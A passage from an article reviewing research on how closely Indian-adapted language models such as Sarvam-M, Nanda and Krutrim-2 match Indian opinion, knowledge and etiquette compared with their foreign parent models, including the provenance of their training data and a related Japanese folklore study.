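The six Indian models are Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, AryaBhatta, Gajendra and Sarvam-M, and they have 7 to 24 billion parameters. The researchers compared them with six models made for no particular country: GPT-4o, Aya, Gemma, Mistral Small 3.1 and two generations of Llama. Four of the Indian models were built from models in this second group, so the comparison also roughly shows what local training changed.

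Agarwal and colleagues placed each model on the Inglehart-Welzel map by asking it each of the map's ten questions 100 times, using ten system prompts. When no country was named in the prompt, every Indian model was further from India on the map than the United States is. AryaBhatta was near India on the traditional axis but close to Western countries on self-expression, and the reverse was true of Gajendra.

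Telling the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global ones about 20 per cent closer to India, but the Indian ones only 6 per cent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that regional training may have made the Indian models more rigid. But some of them may just be bad at following instructions. The researchers had to drop the version of this test with Hindi instructions because most models couldn't follow them.

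Sarvam-M did best of the six. Under some prompts, it was closer to India than the United States is. But its parent, Mistral Small, was even closer, so local training doesn't seem to have brought it there. Changing a prompt's wording can move a model far on this map, so a small difference between two models is weak evidence either way.

### Indian and American answers to 94 poll questions

For each of the 94 poll questions, Agarwal and colleagues compute what they call the cultural alignment differential:

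CAD = Sim(model, India) − Sim(model, US)

Sim is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, so a positive CAD means that the model is closer to Indian opinion. On a question where Indians and Americans largely agree, a model has little room to lean either way. The researchers therefore divide by the room available:

nCAD = CAD ÷ (1 − Sim(India, US))

The result always falls between −1 (fully American) and +1 (fully Indian), because a model's distances from the two publics can't differ by more than the distance between those publics.

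One question is how much of a danger Iran's government poses to peace and to stability in the Middle East. In rounded figures, 51 per cent of Americans say a great danger, 37 per cent moderate, 9 per cent small and 3 per cent none. Among Indians the shares are 13, 33, 31 and 23 per cent. Sarvam-M gives 48 per cent to "great", 48 to "moderate" and 4 to "small". Its similarity to India is about 0.46 and to the United States about 0.83, so its CAD is −0.37. The similarity between the two publics is 0.56, so the largest possible lean towards either is 0.44, and the nCAD is about −0.83.

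Over all 94 questions, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly towards the United States before normalisation, while the other three models were close to zero. After normalisation, Sarvam-M's lean was 22 per cent of the maximum, slightly more than the roughly 19 per cent for its parent, Mistral Small. The parent's figure is derived from its average similarities of 0.33 to India and 0.43 to the United States, and the similarity of 0.48 between the two publics.

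Sarvam-M's similarities are 0.44 and 0.55, so it is closer than its parent to both Indian and American opinion, by about the same amount. The Indian figure would look like a success if it were reported alone.

Asking the questions in Hindi moved the answers slightly towards India. The lean was then significant for AryaBhatta and Gajendra, but it was only 7 and 4 per cent of the maximum.

### What the models know about India

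Local training also did little for the models' knowledge of Indian culture. The researchers used 46 multiple-choice questions about India and 20 about the United States, with every question in every order of its options. The table gives the percentage of right answers for each parent and its Indian descendant:

| Parent → Indian model | Questions about India | Questions about the US |
|---|---|---|
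| Llama 2 → Gajendra | 57 → 45 | 69 → 59 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | 57 → 52 | 69 → 70 |
| Gemma → AryaBhatta | 50 → 53 | 82 → 74 |
| Mistral Small → Sarvam-M | 81 → 79 | 92 → 87 |

Agarwal and colleagues report that even Sarvam-M's two-point fall on India is significant. But their test seems to count all 120 answers to each question as separate evidence, and with 46 questions, two points is about one question. Gajendra's 12-point fall is harder to dismiss.

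The largest loss was in etiquette. In one of 29 Indian scenarios, a guest passes the salt with her left hand, which many Indians would find disrespectful. Mistral Small correctly called this unacceptable, but Sarvam-M called it acceptable. When the prompt named only the country, Sarvam-M got 35 per cent of the Indian scenarios right, about the same as guessing among three options, while its parent got 61 per cent.

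Part of that loss probably has causes unrelated to India. When the prompt stated the norm, so that the model needed no knowledge of the country, Sarvam-M still scored 64 per cent, compared with 78 for its parent. Training may have changed how the model judges behaviour, or how it handles this kind of question.

### A writing test with 115 people

To test whether any of this matters in ordinary use, which a survey can't show, Agarwal and colleagues also had 115 Indians write short essays on subjects such as their favourite food, festival and public figure. Twenty-four wrote without help, 36 had suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and 29 had suggestions from Sarvam-M. The other 26 also had suggestions from Sarvam-M, but with instructions that identified the user as Indian.

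Without that instruction, 92 per cent of Sarvam-M's first suggestions for foods and public figures were not Indian, including pizza, sushi and Oprah Winfrey. For festivals it usually suggested Diwali, whereas GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, which is an American Independence Day custom.

Once the instructions mentioned an Indian user, every first suggestion was Indian. So Sarvam-M could name plenty of Indian dishes and celebrities but didn't do so without that cue. This is what one would expect from a model that has a local persona but doesn't use it by default. On food and celebrities, it fails the first criterion for value rewriting, that a shift should need no cue.

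The descriptions changed less than the nouns, and Sarvam-M wrote about "vibrant" festivals and food in the style of a travel brochure with or without the instruction. Agarwal and colleagues also measured how closely the finished essays resembled essays people wrote unaided. The average similarity was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M and 0.578 with Sarvam-M under the Indian instruction. Sarvam-M's advantage over GPT-4o is statistically significant but very small.

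This test compares Sarvam-M with GPT-4o rather than with Mistral Small, so it can't show what the Indian training contributed. It also covers favourite foods rather than values, though a model that defaults to pizza as its user's favourite may well have similar defaults about marriage.

### The doses behind the models

The six models had very different training, which ought to make them useful for comparing light and heavy doses.

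Nanda is the best-documented case of training on a large amount of local data. Choudhury, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) report in *Llama-3-Nanda-10B-Chat* that they trained it on 65 billion tokens of Hindi mixed with an equal amount of English. They also extended Llama's tokenizer, which cut the number of tokens per Hindi word from 2.61 to 1.19. If they counted the 65 billion tokens with the new tokenizer, the Hindi text contains about 55 billion words.

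Krutrim-2 was probably trained on more local text. Krutrim, an AI company in the group that runs the ride-hailing service Ola, says it used "hundreds of billions of tokens" in Indian languages. It is less clear whether the model started from a foreign base model. Krutrim says it built the model on the architecture of Mistral NeMo, which could mean it used the design alone or the trained weights too. Agarwal and colleagues think the company pretrained it from scratch. But NVIDIA reported in *India Enterprises Serve Over a Billion Local Language Speakers* that Krutrim was developing its model "using Mistral NeMo 12B", which sounds more like adaptation.

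The other models had mostly instruction data:

- Gala, Jayakumar and colleagues (2024), in *Airavata*, fine-tuned OpenHathi, a Hindi extension of Llama 2, on 385,000 examples.
- GenVR's *AryaBhatta-GemmaOrca* lists the datasets used for one of several AryaBhatta models. The sizes in their names add up to more than 300,000 examples, if GenVR used them whole.
- Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-M* describes fine-tuning on 3.7 million prompts, followed by reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and following instructions. The exact parent, according to NVIDIA's *sarvamai / sarvam-m* (2025), was the base version of Mistral Small 3.1.

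In the table, a dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Foreign starting point | Continued pretraining | Instruction data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krutrim-2 12B | Mistral NeMo 12B (the design, perhaps the weights) | Hundreds of billions of tokens in Indian languages | – |
| Nanda 10B | Llama 3 8B | 65 billion Hindi tokens and as many English | 81,000 examples: 39,000 English, 22,000 Hindi, 20,000 on safety |
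| Airavata 7B | Llama 2 7B | Some, through OpenHathi | 385,000 examples in English and Hindi |
| AryaBhatta 8B | Gemma 7B | None mentioned | Probably over 300,000 examples in ten languages |
| Sarvam-M 24B | Mistral Small 3.1 24B | None mentioned | 3.7 million prompts, about a third of them put into Indian languages |
| Gajendra 7B | Llama 2 7B | – | – |

All the known instruction sets are far larger than the few thousand examples a small national project might commission. Even the smallest amount of local data used for these models is large compared with the amounts used in the fine-tuning experiments.

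#### Parents and descendants

Krutrim-2 and Nanda, which were trained on more local text, lean towards the United States, while Airavata, AryaBhatta and Gajendra look neutral. But the models had different starting points, so it is fairer to compare each one with its parent. The next table does this with the raw CAD, calculated from the average similarities that Agarwal and colleagues report. Llama 3.1 replaces Nanda's parent, Llama 3, which was not tested.

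| Parent → Indian model | CAD in English | CAD in Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 → Nanda | −0.14 → −0.07 | −0.11 → +0.01 |
| Mistral Small → Sarvam-M | −0.10 → −0.11 | −0.07 → −0.05 |
| Gemma → AryaBhatta | −0.11 → +0.02 | −0.07 → +0.02 |
| Llama 2 → Airavata | −0.04 → −0.01 | +0.01 → 0.00 |
| Llama 2 → Gajendra | −0.04 → 0.00 | +0.01 → +0.02 |

The Indian models look more encouraging. In English, four of the five lean less towards the United States than their parents do. Nanda differs from Llama 3.1 by 0.07 in English and 0.12 in Hindi, as the compression argument predicts for continued pretraining. Krutrim-2 weakens this evidence somewhat, because its CAD is −0.11 in both languages even though it was probably trained on the most local data.

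The neutral scores could also come from a model answering at random. Random answers can resemble Indian ones, as the question about military rule showed. On the question about Iran, a model choosing at random would again have a similarity of about 0.86 to India, against 0.62 to the United States.

Airavata's neutral score may come from answers of this kind. Its similarity to each public stays at 0.58 or 0.59 whether the prompt is plain, names a country or is in Hindi. It also scored little better than chance on etiquette, even when the prompt stated the norm. Gajendra did equally poorly when the prompt only named the country or a general value. AryaBhatta is much closer than Gemma to both publics (0.59 and 0.57, against 0.23 and 0.34), which is also consistent with flatter answers. The same could be true of Nanda. Publishing a random guesser's score on all 94 questions would largely settle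 whether flat answers explain these results.

#### What confounds the comparison

Even with that baseline, the effects of different amounts of local data would be hard to compare, because the models also differ in size, age, parent and languages, and there is only one model for each training recipe. The parents in these tests are also the versions that foreign developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Sarvam-M was built from the untuned base model, so the tested version of Mistral Small isn't strictly its starting point.

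Nanda's starting model is uncertain. Choudhury and colleagues name the Llama 3 base model in one place and its instruction-tuned version in another. If they used the instruction-tuned version, Meta had already trained the model to act as an assistant before the Hindi training began.

The training method matters as well as the amount of training. Choudhury and colleagues froze all 32 of Llama's original layers, inserted eight new ones, and trained only those on the Hindi and English text. They did this to keep the model from forgetting what it had learned, and the method presumably helps preserve its original values too. Removing the new layers would leave something close to the original network. Gala and colleagues trained a small adapter for Airavata after finding that training the full model hurt its English. Training on 65 billion tokens might shift a model's values more if the developer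 let all the weights change.

These models are also from 2024 and 2025. Sarvam AI has withdrawn Sarvam-M from its service and directs users to a newer model, Sarvam-105B, which none of the scores here cover.

### Indian languages, foreign answers

At least in the fine-tuned models, the results are most likely weak because much of the "local" data is local only in language, as the instruction sets show.

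Airavata's set contains 152,457 Hindi examples, apart from 50,000 English-Hindi translation pairs. Of the Hindi examples, 138,825, or 91 per cent, are translations from five English collections, including exercises written by employees of the American company Databricks and real conversations with 25 chatbots. Another 7,577 have prompts from Indian volunteers, but the answers are translated output from Llama 2. The remaining 6,055, or 4 per cent, come from Hindi articles on the how-to site wikiHow, and instructions for household tasks probably don't express many views on religion or authority.

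The quality control made localisation even less likely. Gala and colleagues translated each Hindi example back into English and kept it only if the result closely matched the original. This is a sensible way to catch bad translations, but it would also discard a translation that replaced an American's answer with what an Indian would say.

Nanda's 22,000 Hindi instructions are machine translations of English reasoning problems. Some are in formal Hindi and the rest are in the mix of Hindi and English that people use in text messages. The developers clearly cared about how Indians write, but changing the style of a logic puzzle doesn't change the values it contains. AryaBhatta's datasets are similar. They include mathematics problems and versions of Alpaca in Tamil, Gujarati, Bengali and Odia. An OpenAI model wrote Alpaca's answers.

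Nanda was trained on about 1,400 times as much Hindi pretraining text as Hindi instruction text, even after its developers repeated the instruction text three times. If the persona account is right, this ratio is misleading, because the translated examples come last in training and may still lead the model to adopt an American Assistant persona.

Pretraining text can also contain the output of foreign assistants. Krutrim says that its first model tended to present itself as the product of other AI labs, and attributes this partly to the amount of synthetic text on the web. A corpus of Indian web pages may now contain a fair number of ChatGPT answers.

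#### Replacing the answers of a Chinese model

Sarvam AI made the most deliberate attempt to deal with foreign values. It took English prompts from public datasets and had foreign models write the answers. It found that DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model, wrote the best answers in Indian languages, but some of them reflected R1's politics. Given a prompt about what would have happened if the Democrats had won the 2010 US midterm elections and redrawn the electoral map in their favour, R1 wrote that China respects the right of all nations to choose their own path.

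The Indian company Sarvam AI used Llama 3.3 to check the answers for political and cultural bias, and the model flagged about 0.5 per cent of them. That would be about 18,500 examples if the share applies to the whole set. Sarvam AI replaced these training examples using R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model R1 that the American company Perplexity had retrained to remove political bias, along with prompts asking for a particular cultural tone.

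This kind of check will catch sudden praise for the Communist Party. It is much less likely to catch an answer that reflects American views by default, because an American model did the checking and would probably not flag it. The poll test found that the finished model's answers about Iran closely match American opinion.

Sarvam AI also picked out about 5 per cent of the prompts, perhaps 185,000, whose answers should reflect Indian life, and had a model rewrite those answers with an Indian slant. One prompt was a request for a career plan for a hotel worker who wants to move into technology. There were thirty times as many of these rewritten answers as there are wikiHow articles in Airavata's Hindi set, and they may be why Sarvam-M suggests Diwali. But asking for Indian context changes an answer's setting more readily than its values. The career plan can mention Bengaluru and still assume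 that the worker should put her own ambitions ahead of her parents' wishes.

#### The researchers' own explanation

Agarwal and colleagues also blame translated instruction data, but as part of a broader imbalance. They argue that Western internet users wrote most of the pretraining text, and that a small amount of translated Indian text can't offset it. They expect better alignment to depend on a large supply of good text from local people.

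If the main obstacle is the quantity of local data, India needs more Hindi tokens, but if it is the content, a country could pay its own people to write answers and might need far fewer answers than these projects used. Krutrim-2 is some evidence against quantity being the main obstacle, because it leans as far towards the United States as Sarvam-M, whose developer mentions no continued pretraining. However, Krutrim-2's training mix included synthetic text, and nothing is known about who wrote its instruction data.

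Aya does not fit easily with either explanation. Agarwal and colleagues point out that its training included a large and genuinely multilingual corpus, yet it also leans American. But Aya's developers were not aiming at India, and data from dozens of countries might well pull a model in many directions and leave its original lean in place.

The best outside evidence that content matters comes from Waight and colleagues, who found that Chinese news had a weaker effect after they translated their instruction examples into Chinese. A direct test for India would start with a model like Nanda after its Hindi pretraining and tune two copies of the same checkpoint on the same 22,000 prompts. One copy would learn from translated answers and the other from answers that Indians wrote. If only the second leaned clearly towards Indian opinion, the problem would be the text used in tuning, the last and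 smallest stage of training.

### Japanese folktales and the difference between knowledge and values

Japan has many models adapted from Llama. One test of them shows that a model can gain cultural knowledge, but it doesn't measure the model's values. In *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?*, Tsutsumi and Jinnai (2025) wrote 809 multiple-choice questions about yokai, the supernatural creatures of Japanese folklore, with help from GPT-4o, and tested 31 models on them. For example, the models had to pick the day on which the Ippondatara is most likely to appear (20 December).

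Models adapted to Japanese generally answered more yokai questions correctly than other models with a similar command of the language. In the clearest case, a model from the Japanese company ELYZA got 60.9 per cent right, while the instruction-tuned Llama 3 of the same size got 48.0. Tsutsumi and Jinnai attribute the gains to continued pretraining, and they have some evidence that later training stages add little. Three successive versions of Swallow, another Japanese Llama, differ mainly in their instruction tuning. From the first version to the third, the score for general conversation in Japanese rose from 5.37 to about 7.02 out of 10, but the yokai score rose only from 51.1 to 53.8 per cent.

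Preference optimisation had no consistent effect either. Of three Japanese models trained on translated English prompts with answers by Japanese models, one gained eight points on yokai and the other two lost about four.

The advantage of local pretraining is less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. The first Swallow beat the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 of its size by only 1.5 points. Among the largest models, Llama 3.3 with no Japanese adaptation scored 64.1 per cent, slightly more than either of the two Japanese models built on Llama 3.1. A big enough foreign model seems to learn a good deal of folklore without local pretraining. Tsutsumi and Jinnai acknowledge that other differences between the finished models they compared, such as their tokenizers, could affect the scores.

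The yokai paper states that its questions do not concern preferences, values or opinions. Knowledge and values may respond to different parts of training, with knowledge growing during continued pretraining and a model's default values depending more on who wrote the answers used to train it afterwards. The yokai scores alone cannot show whether this is true, because researchers would also have to give the same models a value survey.

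One earlier Japanese result is more closely related to values and more hopeful. Tsutsumi and Jinnai cite a 2024 study in which Jinnai found that models learned a community's commonsense morality more accurately when members of that community had labelled the training data. This is consistent with the Indian instruction sets, which suggest that whose judgements the examples contain matters more than what language they are in.
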